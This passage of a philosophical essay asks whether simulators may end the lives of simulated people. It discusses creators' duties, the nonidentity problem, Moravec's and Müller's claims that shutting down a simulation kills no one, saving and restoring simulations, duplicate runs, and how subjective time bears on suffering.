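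The simulator might do better to say that she isn't killing Jean, only ceasing to pay for the computer and electricity Jean needs, and that nobody is obliged to pay a stranger's bills for ever. This would be a fair point if she had found Jean already running and in need of help. But she created Jean, so she is more like a captain who invites a passenger aboard and sails out to sea. The captain had no duty to invite him, but now has to take him to a port because he would drown if he left the ship. Likewise, the simulator can't stop running Jean just because she would prefer a magazine. If she runs out of money, she should look for somebody else to run Jean, just as parents who can't cope should look for somebody else to raise their child.

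### What creators owe

Schwitzgebel argues in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) that the idea of existential debt gets things "exactly backwards". If we make someone psychologically and socially like us, we owe her more than we owe a human stranger, because we are responsible for her existence and, to a large extent, for whether she is happy or miserable. Schwitzgebel and Garza begin their earlier paper with the same complaint from Frankenstein's monster, that his maker is fair to everyone except the creature he owes the most. They say that a creator must support the new being, or at least send it into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life, and must not give it features that doom it to pointless misery. Someone who buys such a being or adopts it from its previous keeper takes on similar obligations.

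In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) make a similar claim about artificial life, the field in which researchers model living systems or try to build them. They argue that some of these systems may come to deserve as much moral consideration as nonhuman vertebrates or even humans, and that they would not deserve less because they owe their existence to us. They add that creators may have special obligations to these systems, like those of an owner to a pet or a parent to a child.

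The comparisons with pet owners and parents have different implications for killing. A good owner may have a dying dog put down without asking it, but parents have no such authority over an adult daughter. Jean is more like the daughter, since she understands what death is and can say whether she wants to go on living. An employer has weaker duties than an owner or a parent, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think those duties would fit only a being who could manage without the employer and had willingly taken the job.

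Someone who doubts that creators have special duties can still think it wrong for them to kill the people they create. Even a stranger who had no part in creating Jean has a duty not to kill her. The simulator has the same duty unless creating Jean cancelled it, and the case of Ana and Vijay suggests that creating someone doesn't do that. Special duties would only give the simulator further reasons to keep Jean alive.

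Schwitzgebel and Garza think that someone who runs a whole simulated world may be most like a god. She could adjust people's personalities, send disasters, raise the dead and return the world to a saved point in its past. If her creatures had a word for "god", it might literally refer to her. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that she would have a god's obligations, probably including a duty to make sure that nobody suffers needlessly.

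This raises the problem of evil, the question of why a good and all-powerful God would allow so much suffering. Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, asks the same question about simulators. He assumes that a civilisation advanced enough to simulate us would also be morally advanced and would respect the interests of the beings it simulated. That assumption is optimistic, and he sets aside cruel or careless simulators mainly because he finds them philosophically uninteresting. He thinks that what decent simulators would have to do depends on how far they can predict, correct or stop events in the simulation.

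If the simulators have little control, he thinks we might forgive them for the first simulation in which people appeared, since they couldn't have known how it would go. After seeing a history like ours, they would need a very good reason to run another, such as gaining knowledge whose benefits far outweighed the suffering. Turning off the first one might not put things right, because that could be comparable to genocide. If they have complete control, they could remove the suffering. Since we do suffer, he infers that our simulators, if we have any, probably aren't both benevolent and in full control, unless they left our simulation running by accident and forgot about it.

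Gualeni also suggests that simulators with full control could rewind a simulation to a time before life appeared and then switch it off, so that nobody inside would ever have suffered. This would probably be no better than switching it off directly, because returning a computer to an earlier state doesn't change what it has already done. If Jean had a toothache in the simulation on Tuesday, it is still true on Wednesday that she had one. Rewinding the simulation would therefore end the lives of everyone in it and also destroy the records of those lives. Gualeni makes a similar point about a simulation that computers generate all at once rather than moment by moment. He says that editing it would produce a different simulation and would not change what people experienced in the first.

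Dainton (2002), in *Innocence Lost*, is more lenient about creation. He thinks simulating all of human history up to the present might not be wrong, because most people are glad to have had the chance to exist. He gives more weight to the objection that the simulators would be deceiving billions of people about what sort of world they lived in, but he allows that future simulators might think the "boon of existence" outweighs this wrong. Even if they are right, the simulators have already conferred that boon by the time they consider ending the simulated lives.

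Dainton also thinks that simulations could help people who believe in God explain evil. If we live in a simulation, some of the horrors around us may result from the free choices of a future human of poor character who set it up, in which case God isn't directly to blame. This explanation only works if the simulator is an ordinary moral agent whom we can blame for what she does to us, so we can't also give her God's authority over life and death.

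### The child who would not otherwise exist

The simulator's defence is hardest to answer when it appeals to the conditions on which she created someone. This version resembles a case Gregory Kavka published in 1982. Kazez (2010), in *The Ethics of Procreation*, retells it as the story of a couple who want a $50,000 yacht. To pay for it, they sign an irrevocable contract to conceive a child and hand him over at birth to a man who will keep him as a slave. The master turns out to be fairly enlightened. The boy's life is worth living, he would say so if asked, and he doesn't wish he had never been born.

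Kavka called what the couple did outrageous, and nearly everyone agrees, but it is hard to say whom they wronged. If they had turned down the contract and had a child anyway, they would almost certainly have conceived at a different moment, from a different egg and sperm, and so had a different child. The child who became a slave would never have existed. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, it arises because many of us also believe that a choice can be wrong only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist.

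A simulator can use the same defence. Suppose a drug company wants to know how a medicine affects people up to the age of forty. It will pay a laboratory to simulate a man called Pavel, on condition that the laboratory deletes him on his fortieth birthday. The laboratory wouldn't simulate him without the money. Pavel has a good life and is glad to be alive. When he turns forty, the staff defend deleting him by explaining that the only alternative was never to simulate him.

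This is a fairly good defence of starting Pavel's life, but not of ending it. When the laboratory started him, the alternatives were forty good years or no life at all. On his birthday, Pavel already exists and could perhaps live another forty years if someone leaves the computer on, so deleting him is worse for him in the ordinary sense. Kavka's story has two wrongdoers, the couple who conceive the boy and the man who enslaves him. The nonidentity problem offers an excuse only to the couple, because the master could make his slave better off by freeing him at any time. The laboratory both creates Pavel and deletes him, so it needs an excuse for each act.

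Even if the couple do nothing wrong, as some philosophers think, that doesn't justify the laboratory's deletion of Pavel. David Boonin accepts that they do nothing wrong as long as the child's life isn't worse than no life at all. He suggests that the case seems wrong to us because people who are badly off have usually been made worse off by someone, and we forget that this child hasn't. David Heyd goes further and thinks that creating someone can't wrong him even if his life is dreadful, because we can't compare a person's existence with his never existing. On his view, people we might create have no moral status in our decision about whether to create them. But this holds only until we produce them, so it doesn't support killing Pavel once he exists.

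The laboratory isn't bound by its promise to the drug company, because a promise to one person to kill another doesn't bind anyone. It is also doubtful that we may kill one person so that others will be created, even if requiring laboratories to keep people like Pavel alive would mean that nobody paid for them. Those people wouldn't miss out on forty good years, because they would never exist.

The case is different if the laboratory builds the deletion into Pavel's program from the start, so that nobody can stop it later. Nobody then decides on his birthday whether to delete him, so any wrong must lie in creating him on those terms. The laboratory may have a weaker defence than Kavka's couple, who couldn't have had the same child without the contract because conception depends so much on timing. The laboratory has Pavel's starting state in a file and, if the same file would produce the same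 person, could have run him without the deletion. He would otherwise not have existed only because the laboratory would have refused to run him, and it can't excuse its choice by citing its own refusal. Boonin's defence applies to lives whose flaws are unavoidable if the person is to exist. Only a view like Heyd's would cover this case, because it requires only that the creators could have decided not to create the person.

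Pavel may well say that he would have accepted the terms. Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, argue that this kind of endorsement after the fact isn't consent. It shows that he is better off existing, but he may still have been wronged. They use an example from James Woodward in which an airline refuses someone a seat out of prejudice, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The passenger is glad she wasn't on it, but the airline still wronged her and is answerable for the humiliation. They say the victim doesn't have to exist yet when the wrong is done. If I carelessly pollute your drinking water, you can hold me responsible even if you were born after I did it.

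Their argument assumes that people have claims on one another that do not reduce to making things go better or worse. Those who reject such claims need another explanation of what is wrong in Kavka's case, and some look for it in the couple's reasons and intentions.

### What the person is for

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) shows how a creator's purposes might matter in the case of a simulated person. In its story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers into a conscious emulation named Emma. The company tests her, erases her memories, adjusts her until she has the desires it wants her to have, and sells her labour. It also deletes many copies of her and plans to make short-lived ones that exist just long enough to solve part of a problem and report the answer.

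Bradley and Saad distinguish the wrong of creating Emma from the wrong of destroying her. OpenMind creates her because she will be useful, not because it plans to love her or make her happy for her own sake. It can foresee that it will harm her and that the harms won't be mainly for her benefit. Ordinary parents can also say that raising a child is an important part of a good life for them, but OpenMind is a company and has no life for Emma to enrich. Bradley and Saad think that these and a few other features together make it plausible that OpenMind wrongs Emma by creating her. Because the features don't apply to most parents, one can agree without thinking that having children is generally wrong.

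It isn't obvious how much of this depends on the purpose itself. People have had children to help on the farm or inherit a title, and few of us would say those children were wronged if their parents loved them and treated them well. OpenMind's purpose is different because it includes a plan to do things to Emma that would be wrong to do to anyone. Pavel's laboratory likewise plans to kill him when it creates him. If that plan explains why creating him is wrong, then killing him must already be wrong, and the simulator can't justify it by pointing out how he came to exist.

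OpenMind could reply that Emma's life is good on balance, or that it will give her enough pleasure to make up for the harms. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's answer, which is that I can't justify punching a colleague in the nose by mentioning that I once supported a large pay rise for her. They add that benefits in one life don't compensate for harms in another, just as a thief can't make amends to his victim by giving a stranger a generous present. So a simulator can't excuse deleting one person by citing the billion happy people she has created elsewhere.

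Bradley and Saad also consider whether self-defence could justify the deletions, since an escaped emulation might be dangerous. They reply that OpenMind deletes many copies while they are too confused to threaten anyone, and that killing the later ones would be like assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities could be misused. OpenMind also knew of the danger when it made the emulation, so it can hardly claim self-defence against a risk it chose to create.

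They think OpenMind's best defence of the deletions is that it has treated the copies so badly that living on would be worse for them than dying. That may sometimes be true, but OpenMind can't say it about a copy whose life it has just called good on balance. And if a simulated person's life has become unbearable, anyone who could end it painlessly would have as much reason to do so as her creator, and would have to ask her first if she could answer.

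## Whether switching off a simulation ends anyone's existence

People who argue over whether a simulator has the right to end Jean's life assume that switching off the computer running her simulation would end it, but some people think it wouldn't. On their view, a simulation shows us a world that exists anyway, much as a telescope shows us a distant galaxy, and a simulator who switches it off only stops looking. If they are right, stopping a simulation kills no one, so nobody needs permission to do it.

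### A window on another world

The roboticist Hans Moravec argues for this view in Telepolis' *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*. His reasoning has roughly four steps:

1. We could stop a simulation, translate its data and program for a completely different kind of computer, and carry on there without its inhabitants noticing.
2. Nothing limits how different the new version may be, so in the end even a clock or a book could stand in for the computer.
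3. So the inhabitants don't depend on any particular machine, or on there being a machine at all.
4. So the simulated world is an abstract structure, which exists whether or not anyone simulates it.

For step 1, Moravec compares a simulation to a story, which stays the same story in another language or typeface. When a simulation moves to a new computer, people outside might notice that it runs more slowly or does its steps in a scrambled order, but the people inside go on as before.

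Step 2 starts from the fact that a simulation is a set of numbers turning into other numbers. Meteorologists use a separate viewing program to turn the numbers in a weather simulation into pictures of clouds. If they changed how the numbers represent the weather, the computer would go through a completely different sequence of numbers, but a suitably altered viewing program would still draw the same clouds. Moravec thinks there is no limit to how much the representation can change, so even an ordinary clock could simulate Jean's settlement if we had a book describing what happens there at each tick. We then wouldn't need the clock, because we could just read the book.

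Moravec reaches step 4 by extending Plato's view that numbers and shapes exist independently of us and that we discover them by thinking. He believes the same about every world that anyone could simulate, and about our own, which he takes to be the abstract world that happens to contain us. On this view, people who make simulations full of agony are merely looking at suffering that already exists, so he concludes that they are "not necessarily more wicked than authors of fiction with distressed characters".

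An online commenter who shares this view compares switching off a simulation to switching off a computer after it has printed the first 47,397,123 digits of pi. The later digits still exist, but he can no longer see them.

The argument seems to go wrong at step 2. When we move Jean from one working computer to another, what she decides at one moment still causes what she does at the next. This isn't true with the clock, which would tick in the same way whatever Jean decided, and somebody had to work out her decisions beforehand to write the book. Anyone who thinks a mind depends on its pattern of causes and effects can therefore accept step 1 and reject step 2.

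*Consciousness of simulations and uploads*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, discusses a case halfway between the computer and the clock. One contributor imagines recording every change in every neuron of a brain, then building a second brain whose neurons ignore one another and go through the recorded changes. Another says that thinking about this convinced him that consciousness is what it feels like inside a consistent description of a mind, even if nothing anywhere fits the description. We could instead conclude that the second brain isn't conscious, because its neurons don't affect one another.

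Moravec (1999), in *Existence as Ascription*, argues for the same view in a different way. He imagines an experimenter who builds a conscious AI that lives in a virtual world, and a translating box for talking to it. The experimenter dies on his way home, and the box is destroyed with him. The computer keeps running, but nobody suspects anyone is inside. Years later, someone finds his notes and builds a new box, and the AI tells a long story about its life in the meantime. Moravec infers that the AI existed all along because it could observe itself. He adds that accepting observers whom nobody outside has discovered can lead us to accept every possible observer.

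The story does suggest that a simulated person can exist without anyone watching. But if a cleaner had unplugged the computer on the day of the accident and plugged it in again years later, the AI would have had no experiences from those years to describe. So it seems to have needed a running computer, even if it didn't need the experimenter.

The comparison with pi doesn't help either, because it assumes a life is like a number. Computing the fifty-millionth digit of pi makes no difference to that digit, but the two sides disagree about whether computing Jean's toothache makes a difference to Jean. Another commenter objects that if someone deleted his diary, it would be little comfort that the same text exists in an imaginary library of all possible books, since finding it there would take as much effort as writing it again. Moravec describes such a library and agrees that it has almost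 no content as a whole, because its users have to choose every letter of the book they want. He would add that the characters in some of the books can still appreciate their own existence. But that is true only if a description of someone appreciating her existence is enough to make her exist.

### Why murder would still matter

Moravec recognizes that his argument applies to more than simulations. He writes that if every possible life exists anyway, mistreating a person should be no worse than choosing a cruel action in a video game.

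Moravec tries to restore the moral difference between people and fictional characters by appealing to consequences. Each of us follows a single path through the possible worlds, and we have to live in the world our choices lead to. A game affects the player's future only through her mind, and mostly stops mattering if she forgets it, whereas the effects of physical acts spread and nobody can undo them. Tortured minds might also escape from a simulation and haunt our computer networks. Moravec denies that people are any more real than fictional characters, but he thinks it is worse to mistreat people because doing so is more likely to have bad effects on our own future.

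This gives the wrong reason for condemning murder, and sometimes it gives no reason at all. Suppose a man poisons a hermit in her sleep. Nobody misses her, and he takes a drug that makes him forget what he did. The murder barely affects his future, but he has still murdered her. Moravec comes close to admitting this when he says any sealed-off activity that people can forget may belong with video games. His examples include secure physical enclosures as well as simulations. Joan's settlement in the top-level universe is sealed off too, so his view protects her no more than it protects Jean.

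He also can't easily explain why the consequences for other people matter. Suppose my cruelty today will lead to a riot next year that hurts hundreds of people. If all possible suffering exists anyway, theirs does too, and my cruelty adds nothing to it. The only difference is that I will have to live in the world where the riot happens, which gives me only a self-interested reason to avoid being cruel.

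Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, discusses a similar threat to ethics. Cosmological evidence suggests that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever we do. Bostrom thinks we should reject any view on which this means we can't cause pain or pleasure. His argument can't prove that abstract worlds contain no people, but it gives us a good reason to doubt Moravec. We have much stronger grounds for thinking that a torturer adds to the suffering in existence than for thinking that a clock and a book could take the place of a brain.

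### Algorithmic idealism

*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025) uses a theory in physics to reach a similar conclusion about simulations. It begins with a dying patient in 2048 who has paid a company to scan his brain and simulate it. The patient asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor laughs and says there is a human being now, there will be a computer program later, and there is nothing else to know. Müller thinks the patient has asked a real question and that physics should try to answer it.

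His theory has two postulates. The first is that everything that can be said about you at a given moment depends on your "self state", a pattern containing all the information in you, including memories you aren't thinking about. You *are* this pattern. Your brain represents it, and a computer might too, but the pattern isn't located in either. The second is that you will be in another self state next, and that the likelihood of each next state is whatever an ideal method of prediction would assign to it, given only your present state.

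Müller has worked this out mathematically in a simplified version called the bit model. A self state is a string of zeros and ones, *x*, and the next state adds one more digit, *b*. The chance of getting *b* is

P(*b* | *x*) = P(*xb*) / P(*x*).

Here P(*x*) is, roughly, the chance that a computer running a randomly chosen program would print something beginning with *x*. (The full definition includes an important correction.) A random choice is more likely to pick a short program than a long one, so P is higher for strings with a simple pattern. After a thousand 1s, the next digit will almost certainly be another 1. Similarly, someone whose memories fit an orderly world will probably go on experiencing one.

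Müller applies this to a simulated woman called Charlie, whom you watch on a computer on your desk. What you see happen to Charlie normally agrees with what happens to her from her own point of view. But if you switch off the computer, you will see no more of her, while her own future depends only on her self state, which still fits the world she has been living in. So she will probably go on experiencing that world. Müller says that the shutdown leaves her "essentially unaffected", and that your simulation was more like a movie than a zoo. He says "essentially" because the shutdown removes one of the many possible explanations of her experiences, a world like ours with a computer simulating hers, which changes her chances by an unimaginably small amount.

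This holds only for a closed simulation, which runs without any interference. If you put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house, the woman on your screen will be astonished. But nothing in Charlie's self state made the rabbit likely, so the original Charlie will probably go on living in a world without it. Müller calls the astonished woman a "probabilistic changeling". She is as conscious as Charlie and remembers Charlie's life, but she is a very unlikely continuation of it. In a shorter paper, *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017), he says that running a closed simulation has almost no consequences for anyone's first-person perspective, while substantial interaction with the simulated people has severe ones. A dating app that only reads off the results of its simulations might therefore count as harmless, but OpenMind clearly wouldn't, because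 it tests Emma and adjusts her desires.

Müller thinks this could inform the ethics of simulation, but the claim about shutdowns is a prediction of an unfinished theory. Sienicki described the theory in *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) in terms he now considers too strong, and he urges more caution in a revision of August 2026. He points out there that a theory about which experiences are likely to come next doesn't tell us what anyone is owed. In particular, he thinks we shouldn't infer that ending a simulation is harmless merely because the theory allows for some continuation. He also notes that Müller has proved his strongest results only for the bit model, in which nobody ever forgets anything.

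Even if the theory is true, it doesn't single out simulated people. Under the second postulate, you will be in another self state next, even if you have just been shot. In the bit model, a randomly chosen program might print *x* and then nothing more, which would naturally represent a life that ends. Müller's full definition excludes that possibility and scales up the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 so that they sum to 1. So everyone in the model always has a next state, whether or not they are simulated. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller 2026), a debate between a critic and a defender of the theory, lists death among the situations in which a person's own future may differ from what others see happen to her. Müller advises the dying patient to be hopeful, and adds that the patient perhaps never needed to pay for the simulation.

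If murder doesn't end anyone's existence either, Müller needs another explanation of why it is wrong. He could say that a murderer separates the victim from everyone she loves. Joan's murderer separates her from her patients, whereas when a company switches off Jean's whole settlement, Jean's patients still turn up for their appointments as far as she can tell. This difference is real, but it is a difference between stopping a whole world and removing one person from it. Deleting Jean while the settlement kept running would separate her from her patients as completely as murder separates Joan from hers.

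McQueen's main objection also bears on whether Jean survives. He asks whose chances the theory describes. If people are something over and above self states and jump from one to the next, then a relative you are talking to might jump somewhere unlikely and leave you talking to a mindless shell. If there are only self states, something has to make one of them a later stage of the same person. We usually appeal to continuity in space and time, but Müller's patterns have no location. Müller replies that the theory doesn't need persisting selves. Physicists use the probabilities of quantum theory successfully without agreeing on what they are probabilities of, and he thinks "What will happen to me next?" is a basic question too.

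That may be good enough for making predictions. But for a simulator to be right that Jean will survive, the pattern that comes next must be Jean, not just a suitable pattern, and the theory contains no fact that settles whether it is Jean. It would also be reckless to rely on the theory without being nearly certain of it. Someone who thought it 90% likely would still be taking a one in ten chance of killing everyone in the settlement.

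### Pausing, saving and restoring

If switching off a simulation can kill people, it matters what happens to the data. A company could pause Jean's settlement with everything still in the computer's memory, save it to a disk and restart it later, go back to an earlier save, or delete every copy. Only deleting every copy is certain to prevent her from ever having another experience.

Pausing seems harmless in itself. If the company stops the computer on Monday and restarts it a thousand years later, Jean finishes the sentence she was saying without noticing a gap. The pause doesn't kill her, just as a surgeon doesn't kill a patient by anaesthetising her for two hours. It could still harm her if a friend outside the simulation died in the meantime, or if the computer had only a limited time left to run. Nobody inside would notice the simulation slowing down either, but if the company will scrap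 the computer next year regardless, running it at half speed takes away half of the life they had left.

If nobody ever restarts a saved simulation, it is hard to say when the people in it died. Suppose a technician saves the settlement and switches off the computer to move it to a safer building. The company goes bankrupt, the disk ends up in a landfill, and after fifty years the data decay. Jean's last experience came just before the shutdown, but for fifty years somebody could have given her another one. Perhaps we don't need an exact date for her death. She lost the life she would have had if someone had restarted her, and the people to blame are those who threw the disk away or left it there. The technician switched off the computer, as someone who wanted Jean dead would have done, but she meant to restart the simulation.

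Restoring an earlier save can kill someone as surely as deleting the whole settlement would. Suppose the company restores Monday's save on Friday and overwrites everything since. If the simulation gets exactly the same inputs and leaves nothing to chance, the week will repeat itself and Jean will reach the same Friday. If not, she will have a different week and never remember the first one, rather like someone who loses a few days to concussion. But if the company restores a save from ten years ago, a nine-year-old girl in the settlement will die, because the file contains nothing from which to bring her back.

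In an earlier paper, *Law without law* (2017), Müller describes a case that shows how restoration might look from the inside. An experimenter returns to an earlier self state and forgets what has happened since. Her future depends only on her present state, so for her it is as if nothing had happened, and she cannot learn from any clock she reads later that she has repeated anything. Jean would be in the same position after a restoration, but the girl would not, because she has no earlier state to return to.

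### How much experience a simulation adds

Perhaps simulated people exist only while someone runs them, and even then exist less fully than we do or add less experience to the world. Bostrom considers two brains in exactly the same conscious state. On the view he calls Duplication, they have two experiences that feel the same, while on the view he calls Unification, they share a single experience.

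He defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing someone would be less bad if an exact copy of her tortured brain already existed somewhere. Your own brain might also start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state no other brain had been in, and stop at 10:34, when it entered states that a brain in a distant galaxy had already been through. This is very hard to believe. If Duplication is true, Jean's experience counts in full even if another company is running an identical settlement.

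Bostrom then argues that the amount of experience needn't be a whole number. He imagines a computer that runs one conscious mind. An engineer splits every wire and component lengthwise and slides insulation between the halves, producing two computers and two minds. If the insulation is leaky at first and gradually improves, there seems to be no precise moment at which one mind becomes two. He makes a similar argument about a single computer whose components each have some chance of giving the wrong output but, by luck, all give the right one throughout a run. If the components are almost perfectly reliable, the run produces a mind. If their outputs are completely random, the run only imitates one by coincidence. Bostrom suggests that at some level of reliability in between, the run may produce a fraction of a mind, such as 0.85.

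The person wouldn't notice. Her pain would feel the same as it would with reliable parts, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do. Someone could therefore say that a simulated human matters less because her computer produces only a fraction of a mind. But the fraction would depend on how reliable the parts are, and Joan's mind runs on the same kind of computer as Jean's. If neurons were less reliable than computer chips, the same reasoning would imply that ordinary humans matter less than either dentist.

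Some people in online discussions use the term "reality fluid" for the amount of existence a person has, and think she has more of it when more computers run her. One of them raises the disturbing case of someone who simulates the same society a trillion times, identically each time, and then simulates a private torture chamber once. The victims in the chamber might seem hardly to exist compared with the people in the society.

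Whether the other runs make it less bad to torture a victim in the chamber depends on whether we count her share of the total reality fluid or the amount she has. If shares matter, running the society a trillion times also made everyone on Earth hardly exist, since nobody has run us a trillion times either, as far as we know. Our headaches would then have stopped mattering when a stranger started a computer, which is absurd. If amounts matter, the victim has as much reality fluid as one of us, and torturing her is as bad as it would have been without the other runs.

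### Five runs of one person

In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) asks whether repeating a life adds anything of value. He imagines Alice, a 21-year-old who will die today of a disease that has left her brain intact. Scientists can scan her brain and let her live on in a rich simulated world that nobody outside will ever observe. They could run exactly the same life *N* times, all at once or one after another, or they could run *N* different people once each. Kent can't see why the timing of the runs would matter, but he finds it hard to escape the feeling that a billion identical Alices would be less worth creating than a billion different people.

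Kent distinguishes two versions of this thought. "Replication futility" holds that running Alice's life again adds no value, and "replication inferiority" that it adds less than running somebody else's. One reason for replication futility is that all the runs may amount to a single set of experiences. Kent notes, as Bostrom does, that we could regard any computer as several by mentally dividing its wires, so it is hard to say what counts as one run. He also mentions fairness as a reason for replication inferiority, since it seems unjust to give Alice *N* lives when *N* people could have had one each.

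To see what difference this could make, suppose that the five simulated humans in the simulation trolley problem are five exact runs of Alice. Each run would last another 40 years, and so would the life of the one ordinary human. Let each further run be worth a fraction *r* of the one before. Then *N* runs are worth

40 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*N*−1))

years. If *r* is 1, every run counts in full. If *r* is 0, we have replication futility, and anything in between gives a form of replication inferiority. It also matters whether a sixth run of Alice will carry on somewhere else. The table gives the number of years lost if the trolley hits the five.

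| Value of each further run | No other runs of Alice | A sixth run carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Full value (*r* = 1) | 200 | 200 |
| Half the one before (*r* = 1/2) | 77.5 | 38.75 |
| Nothing (*r* = 0) | 40 | 0 |

Killing the ordinary human takes away 40 years of life. If repeated runs add nothing, killing the five Alices is equally bad when there are no other Alices, but the trolley should hit them when there is a sixth. If each run is worth half the one before, the trolley should still hit the five when there is a sixth, because killing them takes away slightly less than 40 years. These results give some support to anyone who wants to save the ordinary human, at least if they are willing to decide such cases by adding up years.

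But he would be relying on the five being duplicates, not on their being simulated. If we replace the computers with five biological brains in identical vats in the top-level universe, every number in the table stays the same. If we replace the five Alices with five different simulated people, as Chalmers presumably intended, the loss is 200 years in every case. And if the universe is infinite, the ordinary human very probably has exact duplicates in distant galaxies, so replication futility would imply that killing him causes no loss either.

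Duplicates might nevertheless be much more common in simulations than elsewhere. Kent points out that scanning one brain and copying the file would probably take fewer resources than scanning many brains. A simulator who wanted as many happy lives as possible might therefore run many copies of one person. Replication futility gives her a reason not to, but its implications are more troubling for someone deciding how to treat the copies. It would imply that torturing all five Alices in exactly the same way is no worse than torturing one, which Bostrom finds very implausible. It wouldn't excuse torturing just one of them, because she would stop being a duplicate as soon as the pain began.

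Kent also argues that the discount can't apply only to perfect duplicates. If two runs of Alice differ only in the shade of one dot that she briefly sees, that difference seems too small to turn a worthless repetition into a life of full value. So if exact copies count for less, very similar lives should count for less too. But then someone might claim that certain people on Earth have such similar lives that losing some of them matters less. Kent warns that such arguments could become a disguised way of dehumanising people. He suggests that for practical purposes we should treat any two existing human lives as infinitely different. If we do, we should presumably say the same of Jean and her patients, who differ from one another as much as the people in any other town.

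### The last copy

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, proposes that deleting the last copy of an "em", or emulation of a human brain, should count as murder because it deprives everyone else of a unique, irreplaceable store of knowledge and experience. Deleting an em that has a backup seems to him at worst like damaging property. He likes this rule partly because we can apply it without knowing whether ems are conscious.

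If we already know that they are, the rule seems to leave out the main victim. Most of us think murder is wrong mainly because of what it does to the person who dies, whatever she knew. Jean's knowledge has never left her settlement, so if the company deleted the whole settlement, outsiders would lose nothing they had, and nobody inside would be left to miss her. The age of the backup also matters. If the only other copy of Jean dates from her first day at dental school, deleting her destroys everything she has done since, including twenty years of friendships. A backup is also no use to her if nobody will ever run it, as with the disk in the landfill.

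The rule does reflect that we can lose a person for good, which the comparison with pi leaves out. It might also give ordinary humans a special position, though not because they live in the top-level universe. Aaronson explores the conjecture that nobody could ever make a perfect copy of a living brain, because quantum mechanics rules out any general method for copying an unknown physical state. He is sceptical of it and thinks we don't yet know whether it is true. If it is, each of us is always the last copy. Otherwise, hospitals may one day keep scans of their surgeons' brains, and a surgeon who had been scanned that morning would have less protection under the rule than Jean, if nobody had ever backed Jean up.

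## Whether a short existence lowers moral status

Simulator time and experienced time differ whenever a simulation runs faster or slower than ordinary life:

experienced time = simulator time × speed.

Suppose a company simulates a woman called Nadia for one hour at 8,760 times normal speed. A year has 8,760 hours, so she lives through a whole year, in which she has a birthday, learns some Italian and gets tired of her neighbours. At that speed, a life of eighty years would take less than three and a half days. If the company instead ran the simulation 8,760 times slower than normal speed, ten minutes of Nadia's life would take about two months.

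A person can also have a short past or a short future. The night before his fortieth birthday, Pavel has a long past and almost no future, because his laboratory will delete him in the morning. If a simulator starts an adult from a file today, she may have fifty years ahead of her but no real past.

Anyone who thinks that a short existence lowers a person's moral status has to decide whether the length of her past, her future or her whole life matters. If it is her past, status rises with age, and a grandmother has a higher status than her grandchildren. If it is her future, patients lose status as they die. If it is her whole life, a boy killed by a car at twelve had a lower status all his life than his sister, who will live to ninety, though nobody could have known it at the time.

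A threshold would avoid most of this. Perhaps everyone who exists for at least a year of experienced time has full status, and only shorter lives lower it. This rule wouldn't rank any ordinary adult above another, and Nadia would just qualify for full status. It would affect only very short lives, so those are the lives to examine.

### Pain in fast and slow simulations

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky formulate the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time: wherever the length of an experience matters in itself, what counts is how long it lasts for the person having it. If Nadia has a toothache throughout a run that lasts a year for her and an hour outside the simulation, the principle implies that she has had a year of pain.

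They don't argue for the principle, but they show why we might need one. They imagine an uploaded mind that runs a thousand times faster than a brain, so that it experiences about 17 minutes in each of our seconds. If a court sentenced the upload to four years in prison, it would experience four thousand years by the court's calendar, but by its own the sentence would be over in a day or two of our time. If the upload and an ordinary human are both in pain, the upload may have the more urgent claim to relief, because it suffers for longer with every second we delay.

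Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish subjective time from how fast time seems to pass. A stimulant can make an hour seem longer without making the brain run much faster. Nadia's mind, by contrast, runs 8,760 times faster than ours, but so do her clocks and her neighbours, so nothing seems slow to her.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen challenges the idea that a pain is worse if it feels longer. He first sets aside beliefs about how long a pain lasted, since someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes it was five is no better off for her mistake. So if subjective length matters, it must be because of how long the pain feels, and he asks what that feeling could consist in.

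On one theory, we sense how fast outside events are going compared with our own thoughts. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds, perhaps because the student's thoughts were racing. But it is hard to see why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer is thinking quickly compared with outside events.

On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, like those of a film, and an event feels longer the more frames it fills. Nadia's year would then contain as many frames as anyone else's, and we might count each frame of toothache as one unit of badness. Mogensen replies that a mind could have continuous experience, without frames. If we counted each unbroken stretch of its experience as a single frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for that mind than one second.

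He can think of a way in which more frames might make a pain worse. Perhaps we are unconscious for a moment between one frame and the next, and a faster rate fills in the gaps. But if each frame lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, this could multiply the pain by at most

1 + *y*/*x*.

If the gaps were as long as the frames, the pain could at most double, far less than an increase of 8,760 times. It would be worse only because it filled more clock time.

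Jason Schukraft, who has written about how animals experience time, defends the moral importance of felt duration by comparing it with intensity. How bad an electric shock is depends on how much it hurts rather than its voltage, so perhaps it also depends on how long the shock feels rather than how long it lasts. In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of his own argument, Mogensen replies that the comparison instead supports counting how long the sensation lasts, which an ordinary clock can measure. If you touch a hot stove, the length of the burning sensation afterwards matters, not how long your hand was on the stove.

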